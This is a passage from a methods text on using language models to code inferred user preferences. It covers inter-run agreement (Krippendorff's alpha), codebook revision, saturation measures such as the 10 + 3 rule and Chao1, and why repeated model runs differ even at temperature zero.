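Separate runs can meet part of this requirement. Geng and colleagues withheld each of their three models' output from the other two, and an analyst can do the same with repeated runs of one model. Keeping the units independent is harder. Tamme and colleagues usually gave a model 60 passages in one prompt, so its label for one passage could affect its label for the next. An analyst can avoid this by presenting each comparison in a new prompt, but this costs more.

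The larger problem is that two runs of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes on the same comparisons. Alpha counts these matching mistakes as agreement. It doesn't correct for them because it calculates expected disagreement as if the labels had no connection to the comparisons. Settings that remove randomness can bring alpha to 1, since the second run then repeats the first.

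Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish reproducibility, which is agreement between different observers, from stability, which is agreement between the same person's repeated codings of the same material. An alpha between runs of one model is closer to stability, and a study should report it as stability.

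## Revising the codebook until it can be applied consistently

A low alpha shows that coders apply a code differently, but not what is wrong with the code. To find and fix the problem, an analyst has to read the cases on which the coders disagreed, revise the codebook and have the material coded again. Qualitative researchers have long used this cycle, and most of it also applies to inferred preferences. However, the cycle can raise alpha without making the codes better.

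### The cycle with human coders

MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues (1998) describe the usual procedure in *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis*, a guide for teams that code interviews and similar texts. The team drafts a codebook, and its coders apply it separately to the same text. If they agree well, they continue coding, with occasional checks. If they don't, the team reads the disputed passages to find out whether a coder misunderstood the instructions or the definition is unclear, perhaps because two codes overlap. Coders who misunderstood the instructions get more training. If a definition is unclear, the whole team decides how to revise it, since a new definition changes what the results mean. The coders then review the text they have already coded, recode it where necessary, and measure agreement again.

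A team also needs rules for changing the list of codes. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually explicit ones. Two researchers sorted 1,882 messages from undergraduates' chat histories into 42 codes, such as "translation" and "apologies". These codes describe what a message does, but the rules also suit codes that describe preferences.

| Change | Rule in the ChatGPT study | A case from a preference codebook |
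|---|---|---|
| Add a code | A message fits no definition without strain, and at least two others in the same batch raise the same difficulty. | Three choices seem to turn on humour, which no code covers. |
| Merge two codes | The messages under them don't differ in any way that the analysis will use. | "Short" and "brief" always favour the same reply. |
| Redraw a boundary | A definition covers a case it wasn't written for. The usual repair is an exclusion. | "Prefers short replies" covers a reply that is short because it breaks off. |

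Splitting isn't among these changes, but it amounts to redrawing the boundary of one code and adding another for whatever now falls outside.

The researchers logged their disagreements and reviewed them every week. They amended a definition and recoded the affected messages only when the two labels differed in meaning, not just in wording. For example, when a student asked ChatGPT to put a statement about prime numbers into symbolic notation, one coder tagged the message as a formal logic task and the other as a translation request. The team settled on translation and added an exclusion so that mathematical content alone no longer made a message technical. They stopped revising when a whole batch of conversations required no changes.

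### Splitting "prefers short replies"

The full code given earlier for "prefers short replies" excludes replies that differ only in filler, an exclusion a team would probably reach through revision. Suppose the draft definition said only "the user chose the more concise reply", and two runs applied it to ten comparisons. Run A counts the reply with fewer words as more concise, while Run B counts the one with less filler. The last three columns show the labels from Run A and Run B, in that order, before and after the analyst splits the code.

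| | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Draft code | Fewer words | No filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 words | 200 words, with a greeting | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 2 | 60 words | 120 words, with an offer of more help | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 3 | 50 words | 90 words, with a safety warning | yes, yes | yes, yes | **no, yes** |
| 4 | 150 words | 60 words, 20 of them pleasantries | **no, yes** | no, no | yes, yes |
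| 5 | 100 words | 100 words, with a compliment | **no, yes** | no, no | yes, yes |
| 6 | 70 words, with a compliment | 110 words | **yes, no** | yes, yes | no, no |
| 7 | 90 words | 100 words | **yes, no** | no, no | no, no |
| 8 | 180 words | 80 words, with a closing recap | no, no | no, no | **yes, no** |
| 9 | 200 words | 100 words | no, no | no, no | no, no |
| 10 | 140 words, with a greeting | 100 words | no, no | no, no | no, no |

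With the draft code, the runs disagree on four comparisons and alpha is 0.24. In comparisons 4, 5 and 6, length and filler give different answers, and three such cases are just enough to justify a new code under the rule from the ChatGPT study. The analyst therefore writes two codes:

- "Fewer words" takes its threshold from the full code (at least a quarter fewer words) and likewise excludes replies that break off.
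- "No filler" applies if the chosen reply has less text that adds nothing to the answer, such as greetings and compliments. It doesn't apply if the reply merely leaves out facts or steps.

All four disagreements disappear. The split settles comparisons 4 to 6, and the threshold of a quarter settles comparison 7. Alpha for "fewer words" is now 1, which is unsurprising because a program could apply that code by counting words. But alpha for "no filler" is only 0.62, because the runs now disagree on comparisons 3 and 8, where they had agreed before. Run A codes a recap as filler and a safety warning as part of the answer, and Run B does the reverse. The draft code hid this difference because the runs could agree for different reasons. Both accepted comparison 3, for example, but Run A did so because the chosen reply was shorter and Run B because it had no warning.

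Another revision could add recaps to the list of filler and exclude warnings from it. This would bring alpha to 1 on these ten comparisons, but each of those rules would be based on a single case.

The split also changes what the analyst would conclude about the user. In eight comparisons, one reply is at least a quarter shorter than the other, and the user chose the shorter one in four. Under the latest rules, the replies differ in filler in seven comparisons, and the user chose the one with less filler in five. These data therefore give no support to "prefers short replies" and slight support to "prefers replies without filler", although someone choosing at random would pick the reply with less filler in at least five of the seven comparisons 23% of the time.

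### When the coders are models

Human coders can talk through a disputed case, and some of what they learn may never reach the written codebook. Separate runs of a model have only the prompt, so the prompt must contain everything they need, and revising the codebook means editing the prompt. Letting two models exchange arguments would mean they were no longer coding independently. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites Dunivin's proposal to rewrite definitions for machines, replacing the conventions that trained people infer with explicit criteria. For example, a person may know without being told that a safety warning isn't filler, but a codebook for models should state it.

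Models make it easy to find the disputed cases. For *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a software project written entirely by AI, two models from competing companies classified 100 instructions from the project. A researcher read the cases where they disagreed and added a clarifying note to the codebook for each common pattern of disagreement. A person then coded 55 instructions with the final version, and kappa between the person and the models was 0.71 for one model and 0.72 for the other.

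It is less obvious who should settle the disputes. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, compared several answers using transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education researchers had written a codebook of 29 tutoring moves. Six models, each from a different company, used this early version to label 6,595 things that tutors said. The researchers then ranked these utterances by how much the models disagreed, using normalised entropy:

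D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of the n models that chose label c. D is 0 if all models agree and 1 if all six choose different labels. For a yes-or-no preference code, D can't exceed 0.39 with six models, and counting the votes for the less common answer gives the same ranking as D.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the codebook using the disputed cases, with varying amounts of expert help. The six original models applied each version to 4,032 utterances from other sessions, and the researchers compared the models' combined labels with the experts' labels.

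| How the codebook was revised | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | none | 53.4% |
| By the model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts check the model's edits | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7%, depending on the version |
| Experts answer questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5%, depending on the version |
| Experts label disputed cases and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
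| Experts revise by hand over six months | about 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% |

The model's revisions alone didn't help, probably because a dispute doesn't show which side the experts would take. Checking those revisions helped little more. The experts helped most when they decided 120 disputed cases and explained each decision in writing.

The table is weak evidence that three hours can replace six months, because both experts had already finished the six months of coding when they began. They also labelled the disputed cases last, after practising on the other tasks. Their hand-revised codebook scored seven points lower, even though they had the advantage of writing it while labelling the same utterances used in the test. As He and colleagues suggest, a codebook that people wrote for themselves may not be the best one for models. One tuned for models may also be harder for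 people to use.

For a preference codebook, the result suggests the analyst should decide comparisons 3 and 8 personally and write a sentence explaining each decision, rather than approve a definition rewritten by a model. The result comes from only one project with two experts, and its codes were not preferences, but the approach takes little effort.

If people have supplied labels but no reasons, a model can try to reconstruct the reasons. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this for subjective ratings, such as how complex a short story is. A reasoning model rates each story several times, and the method keeps only the reasoning that leads to the rating a person gave. A language model then condenses this reasoning into step-by-step instructions and a more detailed scale. On held-out items, the new instructions improved models' agreement with people and agreement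 between models from different companies. The method could suit preference data in which users have confirmed or rejected statements about themselves. Its weakness is that a model can reach the same rating as a person for entirely different reasons.

A revision may also help some models and hurt others. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their political science tasks, with clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Most of the recent models then agreed better with the human coders, but two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them. An analyst should therefore test each revision on several models, including one whose disagreements were not used to write it.

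Models make it easy to recode earlier material with a revised codebook, but the analyst should also rerun the old codebook as a control. The codes share a prompt, so adding an exclusion to "no filler" can change how the model applies "cites sources", and even the order of the entries can affect the labels. If the labels for "cites sources" differ no more between the old and new versions than between two runs of the old version, the edit probably did not affect that code.

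### Automated revision with LOGOS

Pi, Yang and Nguyen (2025), in *LOGOS*, fully automate the cycle of drafting a codebook from a collection of texts and revising it. They tested their system on video and podcast transcripts, paper abstracts, records of failures by AI agents, and wrong answers to mathematics problems, so none of the results concern preferences.

To produce the draft, a language model writes 20 codes for each stretch of text, and the program groups codes with similar embeddings. A smaller model compares pairs of codes within a group and judges whether they mean the same thing, one is a special case of the other, or they are distinct. The program merges codes that mean the same thing. If a code occurs fewer than six times, the program merges it into a broader code, or drops it if no broader code exists.

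Each round of revision then revisits every text:

1. Candidates. For each of the text's current codes, the program retrieves up to ten alternatives, which are either similar in meaning or close by in the hierarchy of codes.
2. Pruning. It removes duplicates and keeps at most 200 candidates, ranked by similarity and by how often the codebook already uses them.
3. Reuse. The language model reads the text again and selects at most 20 codes, preferably from the candidates. It marks any code it has to invent with "NEW:".
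4. Checking. The program confirms that the output has the right form and assigns the codes to the text.

Pi and colleagues ran ten rounds in one experiment and five in another, stopping after a preset number rather than when the codes had settled. Over ten rounds, the share of codes that were useful for unseen texts rose, but a model's ratings of how well the codes fitted the texts and how much of the relevant content they covered gradually fell. Compared with codes that were never merged or revised, the system's codebooks also had a larger share of codes in use on unseen texts (89% against 21%), but lower fit (0.54 against 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1) and lower coverage (0.57 against 0.67).

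The researchers also checked the codebook for AI agents' failures against 17 codes that experts had developed. The best configuration matched 15 of them (88.2%), missing "conversation reset" and "information withholding", and the average was 80.4%. The matching rule was generous, however. The system condensed 286 codes into 30 clusters, and an expert code counted as found if it matched any of them, so codes could easily match by chance.

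None of these figures measures whether two coders would apply the codebook the same way. The codes are short labels without exclusion rules, and the "consistency" score only compares how often each code occurs in the training and test texts. The frequency limit is also a problem for preference data. With ten comparisons from one user, a limit of six would remove any separate code that applied to only half of them. In a large collection of feedback, it could remove the code for a rare harmful preference that an auditor was looking for.

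### How revision inflates agreement

If the analyst in the earlier example adds the rules about recaps and warnings, alpha for "no filler" reaches 1 on the ten comparisons. This is little evidence that the codebook is reliable, because the analyst wrote those rules to settle those comparisons. A new user might compare replies with a disclaimer, a joke or a repeated question, and the runs could disagree about whether each is filler.

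The evidence for the rewritten political science codebook has a similar weakness. Agreement among the three human coders rose substantially, from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, but the coders were Nakamura and colleagues, who had written the new rules and were relabelling the same 100 texts. Some of the gain may come from what they had learned about the task or remembered about the texts. The models' improvement is better evidence because the models retained nothing from the first round, but it was also measured on the same texts.

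Selecting codes by their agreement inflates the measured agreement, even if nobody edits a definition. Suppose a codebook has 100 codes, and two runs agree on each code 80% of the time in the long run. On a sample of ten comparisons, some codes will score 100% and others 60% by chance. If the analyst keeps the better half, those codes will average about 90% on this sample but only about 80% on the next.

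Vague codes cause a problem that fresh data won't reveal. In the running example, the analyst could replace "fewer words" and "no filler" with one broad code, "chose the reply that was shorter or had less filler". The table uses the labels from just after the split:

| Codebook | Alpha | Comparisons to which both runs assign a code |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer words" and "no filler" | 1.00 and 0.62 | 6 of 10 |
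| "Fewer words" only | 1.00 | 4 of 10 |
| "Shorter or less filler" | 0.79 | 6 of 10 |

The broad code has a higher alpha than "no filler" and covers as many comparisons as the two precise codes together. But it counts comparison 4, where the user chose a much longer reply, and comparison 6, where the user accepted a compliment to get a shorter reply, as evidence of the same preference. An assistant couldn't use it to choose between a long answer without filler and a short answer with filler.

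Dropping "no filler" instead leaves a perfect alpha, but coverage, the share of comparisons to which the codebook assigns a code, falls from 60% to 40%. A study should therefore report coverage beside alpha. Coverage needn't be 100%, because some choices show no recognisable preference, but if it falls during revision while alpha rises, the analyst may have removed the difficult material rather than clarified it. The study should also list the merged and deleted codes, because readers couldn't detect the broad code in the last row from coverage alone.

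Forcing unclear cases into a category, with a rule such as "if in doubt, answer no", also makes runs agree more often, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that it can reduce validity. They suggest marking such cases as ambiguous and reporting a range. Suppose 90 of 200 comparisons clearly support the code "no filler", 80 clearly don't, and 30 could be read either way. Counting all 30 as "no" gives 45% support and counting them all as "yes" gives 60%, so the analyst reports a range of 45% to 60%.

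### Testing a frozen codebook

Reusing the material that shaped a codebook to test it can inflate agreement, so the test should come after editing has stopped and use data that had no influence on the codebook. For preferences, the data should include new people as well as new comparisons, because one person's comparisons tend to share topics and habits. A definition fitted to a user who asks mainly about cooking may work on that user's later choices but fail on a programmer's.

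The test should also include a coder who took no part in the revision. Ammari and colleagues chose not to report agreement between their two human coders, who had settled disputes as a team and amended definitions where necessary. Instead, they froze the codebook and gave it to GPT-4o, which had not helped write it. Its kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 across five main categories, with 100 messages in each. This is good evidence that another coder can apply the written instructions to broad categories, but much weaker evidence for any one of the 42 narrower codes.

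Held-out data can stop being an independent test if the analyst checks the results too often while revising the codebook. Pi and colleagues rightly fitted their codebooks on one set of texts and scored them on another. But their main comparison reports the best round for each collection, apparently chosen using the same scores, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

A study with 60 users could avoid this by dividing them into groups before anyone writes a code. The analyst might draft and revise the codebook on 30 users, compare versions on another 15, and keep the last 15 for a single test of the frozen codebook. If the codebook fails that test, the analyst can revise it again, but those 15 users become development data and the next test must use new users.

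## When more data stops adding new preferences

A frozen codebook can pass its test on new users and still be incomplete. Two runs may apply the codes "fewer words" and "no filler" identically, yet both may lack a code for a preference that nobody in the sample showed. Researchers usually decide whether they have enough material by looking for saturation, the point at which further evidence yields no or almost no new codes. The idea comes from interview research, and the studies below all concern interviews or news articles, so their numbers don't apply directly to preferences.

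### No new codes, no new understanding, no more edits

*Q-Sat AI* (2025), a paper on software for judging saturation, distinguishes code saturation, when no new codes appear, from meaning saturation, when new data add nothing substantive to what the researchers know. Other researchers call a codebook saturated once they have stopped adding, merging and redefining codes.

Codes can reach saturation before their meanings do. Suppose 30 users have yielded 12 codes, and the next user also prefers short replies but wants long ones about medicines. This adds no new code, so code saturation still holds. But it adds a condition to an existing code, so that code's meaning wasn't saturated, and the analyst has to change the codebook to record the condition. *Saturation in qualitative research*, an analysis of the concept, warns that counting codes alone invites false saturation, because codes can repeat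 before anyone understands how they relate.

*A preliminary exploration of different coping strategies used by Korean immigrant parents* is unusual in reporting new codes and changes to codes separately. It reports code saturation at 19 interviews, by which point 95% of the codes had appeared and 95% of the changes to codes had been made. Six more participants were then added to check this. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) point out in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* that if the denominator for such percentages is the final number of codes, every finished study reaches 100%, however many codes the next interview would have added.

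### More people, more choices or more runs

Analysts can add people to test whether the codebook covers a population, though only the part that the sample represents. For example, data from 30 programmers may stop adding new preferences without including any about recipes. Analysts can also add more choices by one person to test whether the list for that person is complete, at least for the kinds of question the person has asked so far.

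Researchers can also add runs without adding evidence. Run A and Run B produced five differently worded statements from the same ten comparisons. A third run might add another, and after perhaps 20 runs nothing new would appear. This would show only that the model had no new statements to produce for those comparisons under that prompt. The user has revealed nothing more since the first run, and another model might produce more statements. Repeating runs is still a sensible way to collect the candidate statements one model can produce, provided nobody reports the result as saturation of the user's preferences.

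### The "10 + 3" rule

Francis, Johnston and colleagues (2010), in *What is an adequate sample size?*, proposed using a rule fixed in advance to decide when to stop interviewing, instead of relying on the researcher's feeling that nothing new was emerging. Researchers first analyse at least ten interviews, chosen for diversity. They then continue until three interviews in a row add no new ideas, checking interviews 11 to 13, then 12 to 14, and so on.

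The stopping rule was tested on two studies of people's beliefs. In the first, a team had interviewed 14 doctors about treating sore throats without antibiotics and felt that it had reached saturation. When the rule was applied afterwards, the interviews did not meet it. Interview 13 had added two beliefs, so at least two more interviews were needed. In the second study, the team interviewed relatives of people with a bone disease, followed the rule, and stopped at interview 17 with 35 beliefs. If it had applied the rule separately to each of the three kinds of belief and stopped looking for each kind once that kind met the rule, it would have missed one of the 35.

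The rule did well, but the test was easy. The interviews had preset categories, and the count of one missed belief covers only 17 interviews, so others could have been missed. Francis and colleagues also counted only beliefs that at least two people shared, because they wanted material for a questionnaire. They call the rule's numbers somewhat arbitrary and don't claim that it suits other kinds of study.

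Thirteen people are far too few for an auditor of preference data. If 2% of users favour toxic replies, a random sample of 13 will contain none of them 77% of the time (0.98¹³). Even a preference held by 10% of users will be missing from a quarter of such samples.

Guest and colleagues offer a more flexible rule. The analyst chooses a base (say, the first four interviews), a run length (say, two interviews) and a threshold for new information (say, 5%), and stops when

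new codes in the latest run ÷ codes in the base ≤ threshold

In an invented example, the first four interviews give 37 codes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven, which is 19% of the original 37. Interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%), so the analyst stops.

They tested several settings by drawing 10,000 random samples from each of three sets of real interviews. The most varied set was 60 interviews with women in Kenya and South Africa. In that set, the strictest threshold, which allowed no new codes, was typically met after 12 or 16 interviews, depending on the run length. By then the analyst would have found only 69% to 76% of the codes in the full set. A few interviews without anything new therefore seem to be weak evidence that little remains to be found, especially when people differ.

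### The ratio of unique to total codes

De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, proposed a measure designed for language models, which they call initial thematic saturation, or ITS. GPT-3.5 read one interview at a time and wrote about 15 codes for it. A second prompt compared each of those codes with the list so far and added it only if nothing on the list had the same meaning. The measure is then

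ITS = unique codes ÷ total codes

A value near 1 means almost every code was new, and a value near 0 means almost every code was a repeat. The value was 66/534 = 0.12 for 39 interviews with software engineers and 53/135 = 0.39 for ten interviews with university teachers of data science. De Paoli and Mathis conclude that saturation was much stronger among the engineers.

Yet in both sets the number of unique codes kept rising in a roughly straight line. They suggest that the supply of possible codes is simply large compared with the number of interviews, and give a formula for the chance that one more interview with 15 codes adds at least one new code to the engineers' 66:

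1 − (66/S)¹⁵

where S is the number of codes that could ever appear. If S is 70, so that only four remain unseen, the chance is still 59%. This treats all codes as equally likely, which is generous to the rare ones, but it explains why a curve may refuse to flatten.

The straight line also undermines the measure. Suppose a model writes ten codes per user, and every user after the first adds exactly one new code. ITS is 0.19 after ten users and 0.11 after a hundred. It falls and levels off even though new codes keep arriving at a constant rate, so it can't fairly compare collections of different sizes. A later reanalysis with GPT-4o, in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), shows the effect. Interviews with parents gave 52 unique codes out of 146 (0.36) and interviews with practitioners gave 49 out of 115 (0.43), but coding both groups together gave 84 out of 273 (0.31),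 lower than either.

Repeated runs make this problem worse. De Paoli and Mathis mention an extreme case, which they say shouldn't occur in practice, where a model reads one interview repeatedly and returns the same codes each time. Ten such runs with 15 codes each would give 15 unique codes out of 150, or 0.10, a better score than that of 39 real interviews. Pooling repeated runs on one user's choices will produce something close to this case.

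### Frequent codes that saturate by construction

*Big Meaning* (Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong, 2025) shows that the usual way of checking whether all the common codes have appeared produces a plateau whether or not there is one. Researchers may turn to this check when rare codes keep appearing. They finish coding, pick out the codes that occurred at least, say, three times, and look back to see when each first appeared. A code that first appears near the end has little chance of reaching three occurrences, so the last stretch of data will seem to add no new common codes.

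An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Each of fifteen users shows one new preference, which the third and sixth users after them also show. User 1's preference recurs in users 4 and 7, user 2's in users 5 and 8, and so on. An analyst calls a preference frequent if three users show it.

| Users | Preferences seen for the first time | Frequent ones, counted back to their first appearance | Frequent ones, counted when they reach three users |
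|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7–9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10–15 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Every user added something new, but the analyst, looking back, finds no new frequent preferences after user 9 and declares saturation at user 13 under the 10 + 3 rule. With 30 users, the same method would find new frequent preferences up to user 24 and none in the last six, so the plateau's position depends on when data collection ends.

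Real data behave similarly. Flanders and colleagues had three people code Malaysian news articles about refugees. Some articles were chosen at random, and others by an algorithm that looked for texts dense with different codes. When the researchers counted frequent codes in retrospect, the 10 + 3 rule was met at 9 codes in the random articles and at 22 in the selected ones. These can hardly both be the full set of common attitudes. When the researchers counted each code at its third occurrence, as in the last column above, the curves no longer levelled off. The 10 + 3 rule was still met at several points, but many more codes followed each one, so better counting doesn't fix the rule.

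The criticism also applies to Francis and colleagues, whose graphs place each shared belief at the interview where it was first mentioned. A belief first mentioned in the latest interview can't yet be shared, so that interview always counts as one of the three empty interviews the rule requires.

### When the model stops before the material does

Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, compared a human researcher's thematic analysis of 99 interviews with GPT-4o's. Healthcare workers were interviewed after going through a stressful scene in virtual reality, and described how it felt, how realistic it was and what they would improve. Their suggested improvements are close to preferences, but most of the codes concern emotions and decisions.

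| | Main codes | Detailed codes | Interviews until no new codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 22 | 15–20 |
| GPT-4o with a guide to thematic analysis | about the same | about the same | 10–15 |
| Human researcher | 7 | 65 | 20–30 for frequent codes, all 99 for some others |

The model's 22 codes did not cover the material. The human's list was three times as long, and a third of the human's final themes were absent from both versions of the model's analysis, so the model's early stop was not the efficiency the paper takes it for. The model gave every main code two or three detailed ones, and a model that codes this coarsely will stop producing new codes quickly whatever the interviewees say. On realism, where the human's codes were most scattered, new details kept appearing until the end of the interviews, so even 99 interviews may not have been enough.

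The comparison is limited because one person developed the human codes, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a longer list isn't automatically better. Still, the gap shows that the saturation point depends on the coder and the level of detail as much as on the interviews. Human researchers also choose a level of detail, and sometimes say so. *It just kind of shows that I went somewhere* (2026), a study of how people share fitness data, had 130 low-level, 58 mid-level and 11 high-level codes. The researchers judged saturation on the mid-level codes, because an interview could add several low-level codes without adding any at the higher levels. The last five interviews added one new mid-level code.

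Instructions can also move the saturation point. The prompt in *Thematic Analysis with Open-Source Generative AI and Machine Learning* (2024) has the model check whether it has made "every effort to use existing codes" and supplies the answer "No new codes needed", which encourages an early plateau. In the automated system of Pi and colleagues, by contrast, the preferred output mixes existing codes with new ones, which encourages the model to keep adding codes. Tamme and colleagues capped each codebook at 30 codes and asked for as few as would cover the sample. They rightly say that their sample of 15 interviews is no evidence of saturation. Studies that report a plateau should therefore include the prompt alongside it.

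### Averaging over the order of the data

An accumulation curve plots the number of distinct codes against the amount of data, and its shape depends heavily on the order in which users are added. Suppose all ten users in a study like short replies and sources, and one of them, a programmer, has three further preferences about code. If the programmer comes first, the curve starts at five and stays flat for the other nine users, which looks like saturation. If the programmer comes last, the curve stays at two for nine users and then jumps to five.

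Neither picture says much about an eleventh user. The average over all orderings is more informative. After m users it stands at 2 + 0.3m, so it is still rising by 0.3 codes per user at the end. In general, if k of N users show a code, the chance that it has appeared after m users in random order is

1 − C(N − k, m)/C(N, m)

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m users from N. Adding up this chance for every code gives the average curve exactly. The final step always equals the number of codes that only one user showed, divided by N (here 3/10).

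Flanders and colleagues shuffled their articles 2,000 times to get average curves and a range around them. The curves for individual codes flattened only slightly, and the researchers doubt that doubling or tripling the number of articles would have uncovered every code. The curves for broad themes did level off. Each shuffle used each article only once, since a repeated article can't add a code. Guest and colleagues drew interviews with replacement, so twelve draws from 60 had a 69% chance of including at least one repeat. They may therefore have met their stopping rules somewhat earlier than they would have without repeats.

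Shuffling finished codes can't show what a coder would have written after reading the material in a different order. If the model sees its earlier codes while it works, the analyst has to rerun it for each ordering, and a few dozen reruns are then more useful than thousands of shuffles.

### Estimating what is still unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, and their estimators start from the rarest observations. If many codes have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. Suppose a study has 60 mentions of 12 distinct codes, of which four appeared once and two appeared twice. Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of codes from the number seen (S), the number seen once (f₁) and the number seen twice (f₂):

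S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 12 + 16/4 = 16

Good–Turing coverage, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next of n + 1 mentions will belong to a code already seen:

1 − f₁/n = 1 − 4/60 = 93%

So the study may have missed a quarter of the codes, but these account for only about 7% of mentions. Covering 93% of mentions may be enough for someone building an assistant. An auditor looking for rare harmful preferences should care more about the four missing codes, particularly since the Chao1 estimate is better read as a minimum than as a best guess.

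With so few rare codes, Chao1 is also very unstable:

| Change to the data | Chao1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 93% |
| A code seen once gets a second mention | 13.5 | 95% |
| A code seen twice loses a mention | 24.5 | 92% |
| The analyst merges two codes seen once | 11.7 | 97% |

Coverage hardly changes, so it is the safer figure to report. The last row shows why merging rules need care, since one decision about wording removes nearly all the supposedly unseen codes.

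Both estimators assume that mentions are independent draws from a fixed set of codes whose frequencies don't change, and that each mention gets the right code. Codes written by a model can violate all of these assumptions. Someone who picks the shorter reply six times supplies six mentions of one preference, so a preference that only one person holds may not look rare. For claims about a population, the analyst should count the users who show each code instead of the mentions. A model that rewords an old preference creates a false singleton, which inflates both the estimated total and the apparent gap in coverage. Filtering out rare codes has the opposite effect. Pi and colleagues' minimum of six occurrences per code, for example, leaves no singletons. Chao1 would then estimate that no codes are missing, and estimated coverage would be 100%. The analyst has to compute these figures before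 filtering.

Even with clean counts, the estimate covers only codes that this model would write under this prompt. If the model never identifies rhythm as a reason a user might choose a reply, that preference will not appear among the singletons.

### Generic codes, endless codes and changing users

A model can get excellent results on every measure in this section with codes that are useless because they don't distinguish one user from another. For example, it might describe every user with "prefers helpful replies", "prefers clear replies" and "prefers accurate replies". After 20 users it would have produced 60 mentions of three codes, with an ITS of 0.05 and 100% coverage, and it would have satisfied the 10 + 3 rule at the earliest possible point. A simple check is to swap the chosen and rejected replies at random and run the model again. If the same three codes come back, the plateau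 didn't depend on which replies people chose.

Another model treats every small variation as a new preference. It writes "prefers short replies about boiling eggs" for one user and "prefers short replies about frying eggs" for the next. After 20 users it has 60 codes, each seen once, but the users may share a single preference. ITS is 1, coverage is 0%, and Chao1 can't be calculated because no code was seen twice. The remedy is to set the level of detail before counting, as the fitness researchers did when they chose their middle level, and to report the curve for at least one other level.

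A user whose preferences change is harder to handle. Suppose someone chooses short replies for months and the curve goes flat, but then they start a new job and want thorough answers with sources. The curve rises again, and no rule applied before the change could have predicted this, because the estimators assume fixed frequencies. Averaging over orderings would hide when the new preferences began, because it spreads them evenly over the whole history. For one person's choices, the analyst should therefore also plot the curve in time order.

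A cumulative curve also can't go down, so a code such as "prefers short replies" stays in the count even after it stops being true. Counting only the codes that the latest 20 or 30 comparisons support lets old preferences drop out, but it loses some current ones that rarely come up.

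## Agreement between repeated runs and between models

A curve of new codes can start to climb either because the user has changed or because the model has described the same behaviour differently. To measure how much a model's descriptions vary, researchers repeat the procedure on the same evidence. They mostly find that repeated runs of one model agree fairly well and that different models agree less. Most of these experiments used interviews or other texts, and only a few concern preferences.

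### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Sampling, the random draw of each next token (a word or part of a word), is the most familiar cause of differences between repeated runs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens. Hardly any of these are likely, but each draw changes the probabilities of everything after it. For example, "prefers replies" can be followed by "without filler", while "prefers short" is almost certain to be followed by "replies".

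Many current models also write out their reasoning, often hidden from users, before they answer. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026), nine of 11 models given the same prompt wrote between about 1,200 and 18,000 characters of reasoning first. This text is also sampled, and the answer depends on it. The effect on reliability seems to differ between models. In a small test by Tamme and colleagues with 60 passages, shortening the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the alpha between its runs from 0.760 to 0.815, while switching off the reasoning of Sonnet 5 made almost no difference.

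Researchers often try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how readily the program picks less likely tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely one. But the probabilities themselves can shift slightly between runs, because computers round their sums and the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 1000, since each sum rounds down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1001.

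In a language model, the order of such additions can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The company Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025, in an article that Willison (2025) quotes, that changing batch sizes are the main reason most services give varying answers at temperature zero. The preferences a model infers for one user can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

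These shifts are tiny, so they matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of processor and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model will probably give the same label every time when it compares texts of 40 and 200 words, but perhaps not when they have 90 and 100. More precise arithmetic largely solves the problem, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), but users of commercial services usually can't choose it.

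A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same output either. It makes the program repeat its random draws, but the same draw gives the same token only if the probabilities are the same. A draw of 0.5003 selects "short" if that token covers the range from 0 to 0.501, but selects another token if the range ends at 0.500. Some services don't accept a seed, and Tamme and colleagues could send one to only three of their five vendors.

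Providers can also replace a model without changing its name, and from the outside the resulting differences look just like random variation. Sarkar had no way to check which version had answered. Ten weeks after the measurements, the provider no longer offered four of the study's eight models, so nobody can repeat it as designed.

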